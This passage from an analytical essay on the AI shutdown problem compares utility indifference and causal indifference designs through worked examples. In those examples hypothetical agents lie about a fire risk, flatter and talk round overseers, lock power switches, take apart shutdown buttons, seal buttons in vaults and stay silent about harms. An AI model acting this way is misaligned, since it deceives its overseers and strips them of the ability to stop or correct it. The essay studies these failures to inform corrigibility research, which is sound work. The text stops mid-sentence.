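Preserving oversight is the easiest of the three, because the agent often needs to do nothing. If the overseer's camera hangs on a pole that the agent never goes near, the agent preserves the camera just by doing its work. Preserving is harder when the camera's cable crosses the shortest route for the diggers. A detour would lower ordinary utility by 1, while crushing the cable would affect only what the overseer knows, so the agent drives over the cable wherever the designers have placed the cut. If the wire from the button crossed the same route, an agent with the cut at the button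 would take the detour, because crushing the wire would lower its utility by 100.

Repairing requires the agent to act, so an agent that does no harm can still fail this test. Suppose rain gets into the camera and the picture goes dark, through no one's fault. The agent has no more reason to fix the camera than the path-specific agent in the river experiment had to pull somebody out of the water. Over time, such neglect can matter as much as damage. A camera with a 1% chance of failing each month has about a 45% chance of failing within five years.

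A warning requires action too, but its value to the agent depends on what people do with it. Assume the wire has corroded where the agent can't reach it, sending a warning lowers the agent's utility by 1, and people who receive a warning have a 60% chance of mending the wire before anyone presses the button. If the cut is at the button or the request, the warning is worth 60 − 1 = 59, so the agent sends it. If the cut is at the received signal, the warning is worth −1, so the agent doesn't send it.

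Suppose the agent notices that its digging has cracked the walls of a neighbour's house. Its ordinary utility doesn't mention neighbours. A warning would help the overseer decide whether to stop the work, but it could affect shutdown only through the overseer's request, and the agent ignores its effects on that request. The warning is therefore worth −1 under every version of the design. If the cracks threatened the project itself, the agent would have an ordinary reason to report them. But it stays silent about harms that its objective leaves out, and people want to be able to shut it down largely because of such harms. Carey and Everitt make the general point that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

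Many messages both help to get oversight repaired and tell the overseer something about the agent. One example is a report that the wire has burned out because the agent overloaded it. The causally indifferent agent values only the repair, so if a shorter report would get the wire mended just as quickly, it has no reason to include the cause. Soares and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent takes extra care to make a subagent obedient, and this helps to convince its programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. A causally indifferent agent would value the subagent's obedience but ignore the effect on the programmers' confidence.

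The agent's reason for sending a warning is also a reason to lie when a lie makes a prompt repair more likely. If an honest report gives a 60% chance of a prompt repair and a false report of a fire risk gives a 90% chance, the honest report is worth 59 to the agent and the false report is worth 89.

Causal indifference does remove one common reason for hiding faults. An agent that wants to keep running may hide a fault because the overseer might respond by shutting it down. A causally indifferent agent ignores that possible response when it decides what to do, so if it would gain from a repair, the risk of shutdown doesn't deter it from reporting the fault.

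### A button with useful parts

An agent with no reason to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button may still destroy the button for some other reason. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that could find another use for the button's physical or computational resources. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a design in which an AI system tries to serve a person's values while learning them from the person's behaviour.

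In Carey's game, a risky plan is worth 2 to a person with one set of values and −50 to a person with another, and the two are equally likely. A safe plan is worth 1 to either. The system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it calculate a gain of 54 where the person would lose 50. Its programmers have hard-coded it to shut down if it reaches the button and receives the order, but it can take a route that avoids the button.

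Carey gives the system what the paper calls a "very naive" form of utility indifference, in which the system gets as much utility from shutting down as it would expect from continuing from the button. If avoiding the button slightly lowers the system's utility, the faulty system goes to the button and the person can shut it down. The person can then get 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. If the system instead gains a little utility from the button's parts, the faulty system avoids the button. The person then loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

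A trivial change in the value of the parts thus decides whether the shutdown button is useful. Carey also considers keeping the system exactly indifferent between avoiding the button and shutting down, but then its choice is undefined. Letting the person break the tie doesn't help much, because the system would be indifferent whenever it could shut down or change the chance of a shutdown, and the person would have to make most of its decisions.

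The more careful version by Soares and colleagues would fail in the same way, because the button's parts add to the agent's ordinary utility when the button isn't pressed. The agent takes the button apart as long as some small chance of a press remains.

On the building site, say the button's parts are worth 1 to the agent. What a causally indifferent agent does with them again depends on the cut:

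- With the cut at the received signal, it takes the whole button and the wire.
- With the cut at the physical button, it takes the cap that the overseer pushes but leaves the electrical contacts, since an imposed press has to act on them.
- With the cut at the request, it leaves the button alone, because taking it would gain 1 and lose 100.

An agent with no reason to damage oversight may still have no reason to keep it. Before the cut, the agent destroys a safeguard if it gains anything at all by doing so, and if it gains exactly nothing, it may either destroy the safeguard or leave it alone. Engineers would not normally want a safety device's survival to depend on there being nothing to gain from destroying it. After the cut, the agent has a reason to keep the safeguard. If the damage would make shutdown certain to fail, the agent destroys the safeguard only if it gains more than 100.

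### Manipulation for a side benefit

The same thing can happen to the overseer's judgement. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which both utility indifference and causal indifference lead an agent to manipulate its overseer, although neither agent would gain by avoiding shutdown.

The overseer is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. The agent first chooses whether to manipulate the overseer, then whether to shut down. If the agent doesn't manipulate the overseer, they order shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulation has a 50% chance of working, and when it works, the overseer doesn't order shutdown even if they want it.

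Without an order to shut down, the agent earns 1 for continuing, plus a bonus γ if it has manipulated the overseer. With an order, it loses by continuing and earns 0 by shutting down. The agent gets the bonus even if the overseer would have let it continue without the manipulation. For instance, a chatbot might send flattering messages because they sell subscriptions, and the flattery might also make dissatisfied users less likely to end the conversation.

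Under causal indifference, the agent's two options score as follows:

manipulate, then obey: (γ + 1) + 0 = γ + 1

leave the overseer alone, then obey: 1 + 0 = 1

The agent manipulates the overseer for any γ greater than 0. Utility indifference gives the same two scores. Carey and Everitt write the higher score as γ + 1 + β, where β is the weight on the shutdown term, but β has no effect because an agent that shuts down when told earns 0 from that term.

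Their printed figures for the overseer also need correcting. They value continuing at −4 for an overseer who wants shutdown and at −1 for one who doesn't, with shutdown worth 0 to both. Manipulation leads to four equally likely cases. The agent continues in three of them, and only an overseer who wants shutdown and resists the manipulation gets it. The average is

(−4 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = −3/2

Carey and Everitt give −1/4. That would be right if continuing were worth −3 to an overseer who wants shutdown and +1 to one who doesn't:

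(−3 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = −1/4

These values also fit the story better, because someone who prefers the agent to continue should not be worse off when it does. The printed formula for the overseer's order is wrong too, because it makes the orders accurate only after manipulation. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) reprints the example with the same formulas and totals.

The conclusion is the same either way. The table gives the overseer's average utility under both sets of values, and the order follows the story rather than the printed formula.

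| What the agent does | Printed values (−4 and −1) | Values that fit the story (−3 and +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the overseer alone and obeys | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates the overseer and obeys | −3/2 | −1/4 |
| Manipulates the overseer and never shuts down | −5/2 | −1 |

Both indifference designs produce the behaviour in the middle row. It is worth more than never shutting down, because an overseer who resists the manipulation can still stop the agent, but less than shutting down every time, which is worth 0.

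By the behavioural standard, both agents are obedient, and both are cautious because shutdown does no harm, but the overseer is not vigilant. With the values that fit the story, in a quarter of all cases the overseer needs to order shutdown but doesn't. The theorems for both designs assume that indifference leaves the overseer vigilant, and the example shows how that assumption can be false.

The agent has no instrumental control incentive over the overseer's decision. It would send the flattering messages to collect the bonus even if it were certain in advance that no order could come. The overseer's loss of judgement is a side effect, like the change in users' tastes in the recommendation experiment.

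A larger penalty for failing to shut down wouldn't help. The manipulated overseer doesn't give the order, and the agent obeys every order it receives, so it never incurs the penalty. Moving the cut wouldn't help either, because the manipulation affects the overseer before the request. The designers could remove the bonus if they knew about it, but they would have to find every feature of the ordinary objective that rewards misleading people.

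Carey and Everitt added the bonus by hand, so the example proves that such failures are possible, not that they are common. But such a failure requires only an action that serves the task and also impairs the overseer's judgement. A report written to keep a client happy could easily do both.

### Could people do the maintenance themselves?

One reply is that the agent doesn't need to maintain its own off switch. Factory staff test the emergency stops on their machines, and people could do the same for an AI system as long as it didn't interfere.

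How far this reply works depends on what the shutdown problem requires. Thornley asks for a useful agent that will "leave the shutdown button operational and within our control". An agent that ignores a corroding wire can meet this requirement, since it leaves the wire as it found it and people can replace it, but an agent that takes the button apart does not. Arbital sets a stricter requirement, that the AI should want to preserve both the button and its own tendency to change its behaviour when somebody presses the button, even if the AI can modify itself. Arbital lists this separately from the condition that the AI neither prevent nor cause a press. A causally indifferent agent with the cut at the request comes close to meeting the stricter requirement, and a utility-indifferent agent does not meet it at all.

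Maintenance by people works best against ordinary wear. If the wire has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and staff test it once a week and repair it immediately, it will be broken about 3.5% of the time. Daily tests would reduce this to about 0.5%. But if the agent has a use for the wire and removes it the day after each weekly test, the overseer will be without a working button for six days out of seven.

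Such an agent may also gain by hiding what it has done. If the staff find the wire missing, they will take it back, and the agent's ordinary utility will fall. The press doesn't cause this loss, so causal indifference doesn't make the agent ignore it. Staff therefore need to make sure the agent gains nothing from the safety system's parts, for example by keeping them physically separate and making them useless for anything else. They also need to be able to find faults without the agent's help.

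Carey makes a related case for handling shutdown in one small module. People might be able to verify such a module, whereas a design that depends on the agent's whole picture of human values being right can fail in many ways. A small module is also easier to maintain. But the hard-coded shutdown response in Carey's game worked perfectly and still didn't protect the person, because the faulty system could bypass it. Even if people maintain the module well, the agent must also have a reason not to bypass it.

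People are much less likely to be able to maintain the later links. An agent that writes new software for its machines every hour could create disobedient subagents faster than anyone could inspect them, and its own shutdown program may be too complicated for an outsider to check. Causal indifference has the agent maintain these links wherever the cut is, so it combines quite well with maintenance by staff. The designers can cut the chain at the button or the request, leave everything after that point to the agent, and have staff maintain the equipment before it. Utility indifference would leave staff to maintain the whole chain, including the machines.

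The overseer must also know when to order a shutdown. Staff can test the button, the wire, the agent's response and the machines together by ordering a shutdown when nothing is wrong, but this doesn't test whether the overseer would recognize a real need for one. For that, the overseer needs sources of information that the agent doesn't control, such as separate cameras or inspectors who visit the site, and enough expertise to understand what they see. That expertise will be harder to find as agents take on work that few people can follow. If the overseer depends on the agent's log, they can't distinguish a week without accidents from a week in which the log failed to record them. Staff could check the log by occasionally staging a small accident and seeing whether it appears, but they would learn little about kinds of harm they hadn't thought to stage.

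## Can causal indifference give an agent reasons to work against oversight?

It can, because the design removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the button but not its incentive to block the other ways overseers can stop it. Jessica Taylor raised this objection in the 2016 post that set out causal indifference, and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing it out. Taylor's other objection is that the agent treats whether the button is pressed as independent of the people who press it, so it accepts bets that are bad given what it knows.

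### Betting on a button that ignores its overseers

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer will try to press the shutdown button, which works 99% of the time and never goes down by itself. The agent knows this. Somebody offers it a bet in ordinary utility. It wins 2 if the overseer tries to press the button and the button stays up, and it loses 1 if the overseer doesn't try. If the button goes down, the bet is off. By the agent's own figures, the bet is worth

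0.5 × 0.01 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.49

However, the agent calculates its ordinary utility for a world in which an outside force holds the button up. The force doesn't change what the overseer wants, so the overseer still tries to press the button half the time, and every attempt fails. In that world the bet is worth

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The agent therefore accepts. Taylor expected such offers to come from another agent with more conventional beliefs, which could make an average profit of 49 from 100 of these bets. Because the other agent would also win whenever the overseer didn't try to press the button, it would have a motive to discourage the overseer from trying, even though the causally indifferent agent had none.

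The forum post *stop buttons and causal graphs*, which independently proposes the same design, gives examples of this disregard for evidence. The agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and reacts only when the button goes down. If somebody leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid standing on it.

Utility indifference also distorts the agent's beliefs, but by conditioning. The agent considers only the cases in which the button stays up, and in 99% of those the overseer never tried to press it, so the agent refuses Taylor's kind of bet but accepts a different one. The table uses the same figures as before and assumes that the bets don't affect the shutdown utility. Each agent accepts a bet if the agent assigns it a positive value.

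| Bet | Real value | Value under utility indifference | Value under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 if the button stays up, lose 50 if it goes down | −24.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Win 1 if the overseer doesn't try to press, lose 50 if they do | −24.5 | 0.5 | −24.5 |
| Win 2 if an attempt to press fails, lose 1 if there is no attempt | −0.49 | −0.97 | 0.5 |

Both agents bet that the button won't be pressed. The utility-indifferent agent also bets that the overseer won't want to press it, while the causally indifferent agent also bets that the button won't do what the overseer wants. If the shutdown utility counted losses from bets, a causally indifferent agent with equal weights would refuse the bet against a press, because it would gain 1 in one world and lose 50 in the other. A utility-indifferent agent would still accept, because its compensation would make up the loss. According to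 the forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, it would even risk a million paperclips to win one, however likely the press was.

People keep rediscovering the idea of compensating an agent when a button is pressed. In an online exchange in 2025, a participant imagined Bob walking to Tower Bridge in London, where he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a payment keeps his expected earnings the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. Bob has no reason to interfere with the button, but he also won't take a route that keeps him near both places if it adds even a minute to his walk to the bridge.

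The participant then recognised that this was very similar to Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known correction for managing the news. The payment depends on where Bob is when somebody presses the button, so he can't gain by arranging a press after bad luck. But if the payment also covered what he would have won from bets, he would still bet against a press at any odds.

### Can an indifferent agent bet sensibly?

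The impossibility proof shows that any agent that always satisfies two attractive conditions must have circular preferences. The "sane pure bets" condition requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions make a press equally likely. The "weak indifference" condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it has the higher expected utility both given a press and given no press, however it affects the chance of a press.

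The original example is about bets on a war and a courier who talks kings into surrendering, but its numbers also fit an agent that can bet on its own shutdown. The agent can behave alarmingly or reassuringly, and it can bet that its shutdown button will be pressed or that it won't. A bet costs 0.1 if the agent's behaviour makes that outcome likely, and is otherwise free.

| Plan | Value with no press | Value with a press | Chance of a press | Expected value |
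|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm people, bet on no press | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Alarm people, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Reassure people, bet on a press | 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reassure people, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

The sane pure bets condition requires an agent that alarms people to bet on a press, and one that reassures them to bet on no press, because these bets have the higher expected value. But weak indifference requires the agent to prefer reassuring people and betting on a press to alarming them and betting on a press, since the first plan is worth 0.1 more in both cases. For the same reason, the agent must prefer alarming people and betting on no press to reassuring them and betting on no press. So for each of the four plans, there is another that the agent must prefer.

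Utility indifference avoids this circularity by considering only a plan's value if the button is not pressed. The agent therefore alarms people and bets that there will be no press, a plan really worth 0.1. If both utilities count the winnings, a causally indifferent agent that weights them equally adds a plan's value with a press to its value without one. The sum is 1 for each bad plan and 0.8 for each good one, so this agent also chooses a plan worth 0.1.

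Causal indifference can violate the weak indifference condition as well. Suppose a coin toss makes ordinary work worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails, while a shutdown is worth 0 after heads and 10 after tails. If the agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button only on tails, work and shutdown are each worth 10 when they happen. Without the arm, each is worth 5 on average. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to build the arm. A causally indifferent agent gains nothing from the arm, because intervening to set the button to pressed or unpressed doesn't change the coin.

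A reader of the proof argued that people shouldn't want the sane pure bets condition either. Suppose an AI tasked with raising human intelligence can either run careful studies or release a virus that also makes everyone love the AI. A press is very unlikely in both cases, and the virus gets results sooner, so the condition requires the AI to prefer the virus. The reader instead proposed "causal utility mixing", a version of causal indifference with adjustable weights. But that design would also choose the virus unless the shutdown utility penalised it, because the virus gets results sooner even if an intervention rules out a press.

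In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader pointed out that Wentworth and Lorell's agent, whose two parts each assume a fixed button state, also makes bad bets about the button. Another participant thought this might be tolerable, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. One suggested remedy was a third part that knows the real probabilities and only wants to make money by betting against the other two. Nobody knew whether this part would have a reason to influence the button. It might well have one, because if it had bet on a press, it would gain from one. The theorem also implies that if any such remedy made all the agent's bets sensible, the agent would have to give up weak indifference or have circular preferences.

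### When the button doesn't work

Bad bets mostly waste resources. Taylor's other, more serious objection is that the agent has a reason to resist its overseers. In the imagined world without a press, the button stays up even if people push it. They would then try something else, such as bombs in Taylor's example. Bombs would reduce the agent's ordinary utility, so it gains by making sure people don't use them.

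On the building site, suppose there is a 30% chance that the overseer will want to stop the work. A proper shutdown after a button press is worth 2. If the button fails, the overseer will turn off the power at a switch by the gate, and the project will be worth 0 instead of 10. The agent can lock the switch, which lowers its utility by 0.5. It can also talk the overseer out of wanting a shutdown, which lowers its utility by 0.2.

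| First action | U_N with no press imposed | U_S with a press imposed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer and the switch alone | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Lock the switch | 9.5 | 2 | 11.5 |
| Talk the overseer out of wanting a shutdown | 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 |

The agent talks the overseer round. It does so to protect the power supply and ignores the effect on the button, but an overseer who no longer wants a shutdown won't press the button either. The agent has therefore undermined the very instruction that it was designed not to influence. The diagram shows why:

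first action → overseer's wish ╳ button → shutdown

first action → overseer's wish → power switch → shutdown

The intervention deletes the arrow from the overseer's wish to the button. The second route remains, so the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over that wish. A more reliable button wouldn't help, because the intervention holds even a perfect button in the up position. Designers could tell people not to use other means if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. That instruction would also leave people helpless if the button really jammed.

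Taylor counts this as a problem for utility indifference as well. It is one for Armstrong's original detonator, since the AI acts as if the detonator will fail, regardless of what people want. The version by Soares and colleagues does better because it conditions on the state of the button. If the button works 99% of the time, an overseer who hasn't pressed it almost certainly doesn't want a shutdown. Leaving everything alone then scores about 9.96, more than either form of interference. The agent would try to persuade the overseer not to shut it down only if the button failed more than about 5% of the time. But if people tended to use the power switch without trying the button first, both designs would give the agent a reason to stop them.

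### Cutting more routes

The designers could also hold the power switch on in both imagined worlds. The agent would then gain nothing by locking the switch or persuading the overseer to protect it. But it would have no reason to keep the switch working, and if the parts were worth 0.1, it would take the switch apart. To prevent this, the designers could add a third imagined world in which an outside force turns the power off and the agent scores by shutting down properly. The agent would then maintain everything between the switch and the shutdown, but not the path people use to reach the switch.

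Designers must treat every other way of stopping the work the same way, and any they forget stays in the objective. People might block deliveries, close the gates or call the police, and a capable agent may think of routes that its designers haven't. Ten routes that can each be open or closed also give 1,024 combinations. Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving the agent a separate part for each possible set of instructions, and a reader objected that so many parts with vetoes would block everything. If each of 1,024 parts independently had a 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would survive about once in 30,000 times.

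A single cut further back in the causal chain can cover several routes to shutdown. *Stop button*, a forum post, makes the cut at a person's wish to press the button. In one imagined world, somebody wants to press it, and the agent scores if the button is pressed and the agent shuts down. In the other, nobody wants to press it, and the agent scores for its ordinary task. Nobody in the second world turns to bombs or the power switch if the intervention removes people's wish to stop the agent by any means, but Taylor's objection still applies if it removes only their wish to press that button.

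This agent has a reason to keep the button within people's reach. The post considers an AI so successful that people want to destroy its button. The AI would do worse if it let them, because nobody could then stop it in the world where somebody wants to stop it. It therefore explains to them why they should keep the button. But it also has a reason to watch people constantly for signs that they want to press the button, so that it can press the button for them. It even has a reason to keep people alive in conditions worse than death, because they can't press the button if they are dead.

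The agent also has no reason to make its machines shut down with it. The post describes a case in which the AI stops when told to but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both parts of its objective still score highly. This happens because the shutdown utility covers only the button and the AI itself, not because of where the cut is made. If the shutdown utility also counted the drones, the agent would have a reason to make them stop.

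A critic in the discussion also worried that the agent might frighten people to find out early which of the two worlds it is in, by watching whether they reached for the button. In the earlier example of ordering building materials, waiting scored 11.5. If a scare lowered the score by 0.1 in each world and immediately revealed which world the agent was in, the agent would score 9.9 + 1.9 = 11.8, so it would frighten people rather than wait.

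The reply was that designers would train the agent with simulated people whose wish to stop it never depended on its behaviour, so it would learn nothing by frightening them. The critic answered that real people do react to an AI's behaviour. An agent trained this way would be in an unfamiliar situation as soon as it dealt with real people, so its good behaviour in training would be poor evidence of how it would treat them.

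### A vault for the button

Wentworth and Lorell apply causal indifference to the shutdown button, so both parts of their agent act as if nothing could influence whether the button is pressed. They argue that the agent therefore won't try to manipulate the button. They are less confident of this than of their other claims, partly because bets with outsiders might give the agent a reason to interfere with it.

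A reader of the proposal found another reason for the agent to work against oversight. Both parts want an accurate report of the button's state, since each expects the button to give it full control. They would let people press the button but object to anyone cutting its wires or blocking the camera that watches it. The reader concluded that both would want the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people nearby.

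The same problem arises in the original form of causal indifference if the cut is at the physical button. Suppose people working near the button have a 5% chance of breaking its wire by accident, failing to stop after a press loses 100, and a vault costs 1. With equal weights, the vault is worth

100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4

The agent builds the vault, so the overseer can no longer reach the button. The agent keeps people out for the same reason it looks after the wire, and that reason had seemed to be an advantage of causal indifference. If the cut were at the overseer's attempt to press the button, the agent wouldn't build a vault, because the vault would block the attempt and the agent would lose 100.

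The second part's veto doesn't protect the button either. A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* asked whether that part would veto removing the button, and the answer was no, because that part assumes the button will be pressed anyway. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their agent wouldn't particularly care if its work happened to kill its operators.

Taylor's objection about other means of shutdown applies to this design too. The part that pursues the ordinary task gains by locking the power switch. The part whose goal is shutdown expects the agent to stop by itself once the button is pressed, so it has no reason to veto the lock unless the lock makes a proper shutdown harder.

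The veto may block useful work instead. A reader gave the example of an investment that loses 1 at first and then gains 10 at every later step. The second part is certain that a shutdown comes next, so it might consider only the loss and veto the investment. The reply was that this depends on the shutdown utility, which needn't count a loss to the ordinary task as a loss.

### Which premises do the designs give up?

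Thornley's theorems help to show how each design avoids interfering with the button, and why the protection ends where it does. The first theorem, on agents that can leave the button alone, prevent a press or cause one, has six premises:

- The agent evaluates each action by predicting what will follow from it, including the chance of a press (Backward Induction).
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of that outcome (Better Chances).
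- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose (Option Set Independence).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (Transitivity, slightly simplified).
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes that it values equally.

The proof mostly follows from the first two. An agent that prefers the outcome without a press will try to prevent one, because trying makes that outcome more likely.

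This conclusion does not apply to an agent with no preference between being shut down and carrying on, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most 6.

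Utility indifference makes the agent indifferent anyway by varying the compensation with the circumstances. Thornley points out that this gives up Option Set Independence, because the value of a shutdown then depends on what the agent could otherwise have expected to achieve. Thornley's own design gives up Completeness instead.

Causal indifference is best described as giving up part of Backward Induction. The agent may greatly prefer carrying on to being shut down, but it evaluates its actions as if the button were equally likely to be pressed whatever it does. Thornley doubts that an agent could be useful without Backward Induction, since it wouldn't think even one step ahead. But a causally indifferent agent does think ahead about everything except whether the button will be pressed.

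That exception doesn't extend to the power switch. The agent predicts how its actions will affect the chance that somebody turns off the power, and it prefers that nobody does. It can satisfy all six premises with the switch in place of the button, so the first theorem applies and the agent will reliably try to stop people from using the switch.

Thornley's third theorem shows that even slightly patient agents will sometimes give up something now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, depending on which outcome they prefer. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one will give up the 50 and use those resources to prevent a shutdown, if that lets it discover the 101.

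## Which requirements of the shutdown problem does each proposal meet?

Causal indifference meets more of the requirements that Soares and colleagues listed than utility indifference does, but mostly under assumptions. The table covers the five formal requirements, then the four informal marks of a corrigible agent. Soares and colleagues gave the verdicts on utility indifference in the first five rows, and the other verdicts follow from the worked examples. "The cut" is the point where the intervention breaks the chain from the overseer to the shutdown.

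| Requirement | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Formal 1: reason to shut down after a press | Met | Met |
| Formal 2: no reason to prevent a press | Not met | Met if the agent has nothing else to gain from what prevents it |
| Formal 3: no reason to cause a press | Not met | Met if the agent has nothing else to gain from what causes it |
| Formal 4: subagents obey too | Not met | Met if the penalty for failing to stop is large enough |
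| Formal 5: otherwise maximises U_N | Met if "otherwise" means acting as if no press will come | Met if "otherwise" leaves out the cost of staying able to stop |
| Informal 1: tolerates or assists correction | Not met | Met if the button is the only means of correction |
| Informal 2: does not manipulate or deceive | Not met | Not met |
| Informal 3: repairs or reports broken safety measures | Not met | Met only for faults after the cut |
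| Informal 4: preserves people's ability to correct it | Not met | Met only for what comes after the cut |

Once the button is pressed, both agents try to shut down because their choice can then affect only the shutdown utility, but they may not succeed.

Utility indifference fails the second and third formal requirements because the agent manages the news by building an arm that presses the button on tails and removing one that presses it on heads. The design would meet both requirements if button presses were unrelated to how the task was going and the agent couldn't change that. But people want a shutdown button so they can react to how the task is going.

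Causal indifference gives an agent no reason to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, but the agent may have some other reason to prevent one. For example, if people could also turn off the power, the agent would gain by talking them out of wanting a shutdown. If the design cuts the causal link at people's wish to stop the agent, it might also frighten them into deciding early. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage one, though causal indifference gives it no reason to do so.

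The two designs resolve the tension between the fourth and fifth formal requirements differently. The causally indifferent agent will give up ordinary utility to keep its subagents obedient, so it falls short of maximising U_N by that amount, whereas the utility-indifferent agent won't give up any. Soares and colleagues accept that utility indifference meets the fifth requirement on a suitable interpretation, but they dislike how it does so, because the agent acts as if nobody could press the button.

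Utility indifference does worse on the informal requirements. The agent would try to change its overseers' habit of shutting it down after good news, so it doesn't reliably tolerate correction, and it won't give up ordinary utility to repair anything. A causally indifferent agent maintains only what lies between the cut and the shutdown. It also fails the requirement against manipulation and deception outright, because it will flatter an overseer for a side benefit and invent a fire risk to get a wire mended sooner.

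### What the two guarantees assume

Carey and Everitt prove one guarantee for each design. In both, the shutdown utility is 0 if the agent stops and −k if it doesn't, and the design works for some value of k if its conditions hold. Proposition 16, on utility indifference, has four conditions. Proposition 17, on causal indifference, has two, because it combines vigilance and caution into one condition and has no condition on the probability of a shutdown order.

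| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The overseer stays vigilant after any first action that maximises U_N given no press | For every large enough k, the overseer stays vigilant under the policies with the highest score |
| Ability to stop | After any such first action, the agent can still obey every order that comes | At least one obedient policy exists |
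| Chance of an order | Under every policy, an order may come or may not | No condition |
| Caution | Shutdown does no net harm under any policy | Shutdown does no net harm under the policies with the highest score |
| Result | Weak shutdown instructability | Full shutdown instructability |

The vigilance condition rules out manipulation that raises the AI's utility. A chatbot of either design violates it if flattering users raises its utility and makes them less likely to leave when they should.

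The condition on the ability to stop rules out the machinery example for utility indifference, because the agent's preferred software leaves it unable to obey. For causal indifference, obedient software only has to exist, so the condition excludes only cases in which nothing the agent does could guarantee a shutdown. But such cases may be common, since obedience means shutting down with probability 1. If even the best wire has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, no policy is obedient and Proposition 17 doesn't apply. With a large enough k, the agent would still choose a policy with the lowest possible chance of failure.

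Only utility indifference needs the condition on the chance of a shutdown order, because its compensation term would otherwise be undefined. The condition excludes any case in which the agent could make a button press certain or impossible, for instance by destroying the button, even if the agent would never do so.

The caution condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. Utility indifference violates this condition if any available policy would make the agent indispensable, while causal indifference violates it only if the agent would choose such a policy.

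### Weak and full instructability

Both standards require vigilance and caution, but they define obedience differently:

weak: P(press and no shutdown) = 0

full: P(shutdown | do(press)) = 1

Suppose a chatbot lets unhappy users leave but would ignore a happy user who asked to leave. If happy users never ask, the chatbot obeys every order it receives, so it meets the weak standard. It fails the full standard because it would ignore the happy users if somebody made all users ask to leave.

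The difference does not affect the chatbot's average value as long as happy users never ask to leave. Carey and Everitt's argument that an instructable agent does no harm on average relies only on the agent obeying orders it actually receives, so it works for the weak standard too.

Utility indifference achieves only the weak standard because the agent's score is an average over orders that actually occur. If Carey and Everitt's version of the agent chooses its whole policy in advance, its response to an order that never comes does not affect that score. Causal indifference imposes the order in every situation, so each response affects the score.

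Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions. This came close to testing full obedience, because the experimenters decided when a request would come. That also means their tests can't show whether a model would have kept its overseer from making the request, since everything before the request was already recorded.

### Why a large enough penalty works

The proof of Proposition 17 compares a disobedient policy with an obedient one. Let η be the largest size, positive or negative, that the expected ordinary utility of any policy can have in the world without a press. Let q be the chance that the disobedient policy fails to stop when an intervention imposes a press. Then

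score of the disobedient policy ≤ η − kq

score of the obedient policy ≥ −η

The obedient policy therefore outperforms a disobedient one whenever k is greater than 2η/q. Because the model has a finite number of policies, some k is large enough for the obedient policy to outperform every disobedient one. This argument requires that an obedient policy exist. The proof derives vigilance and caution directly from the first condition.

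In the machinery example, the obedient software is worth 10 in ordinary utility and the software that ignores a press is worth 11. Here η is 11 and q is 1, so the proof requires a k above 22, but any k above 1 would be enough because the disobedient software gains only 1.

The printed proof bases η on the best policy alone, a small mistake that Carey repeats in the 2024 thesis. Suppose the best policy is disobedient and worth 1, while the only obedient policy is worth −100. The printed formula then gives k > 2 as sufficient, but k has to exceed 101. Taking η over all policies, as above, fixes the proof without changing the result.

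Under utility indifference, no value of k would be enough, because the compensation term cancels the penalty when the agent chooses its first action. Proposition 16 therefore has to assume that the agent will still be able to stop.

### Does indifference leave the overseer vigilant?

Carey and Everitt can prove that the agent has no motive to influence the order, but the guarantees also require the overseer to give the right order. They call the vigilance condition a "bridging assumption" because it connects the two.

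The assumption that an agent has no reason to deceive its overseer except to avoid shutdown is most plausible when the agent's work hardly affects the overseer and the overseer has other sources of information. An agent that plans delivery routes, for example, has little other reason to deceive anyone. If it is indifferent to shutdown, and deception takes any effort and brings no other benefit, it won't deceive. The assumption is much less plausible for a chatbot that earns money by holding people's attention, or for an agent that writes the reports its overseer relies on.

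It also helps if the overseer is willing to stop the agent when in doubt, even though this may mean more shutdowns than necessary. But this can make the agent much less useful. Suppose a week's work on the building site is normally worth 10, but −60 in weeks when the digging cracks a neighbour's walls, and stopping is worth 0. The agent has no reason to mention the cracks, and the overseer can't find out about them in time.

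If cracks appear in 10% of weeks, letting the work continue is worth

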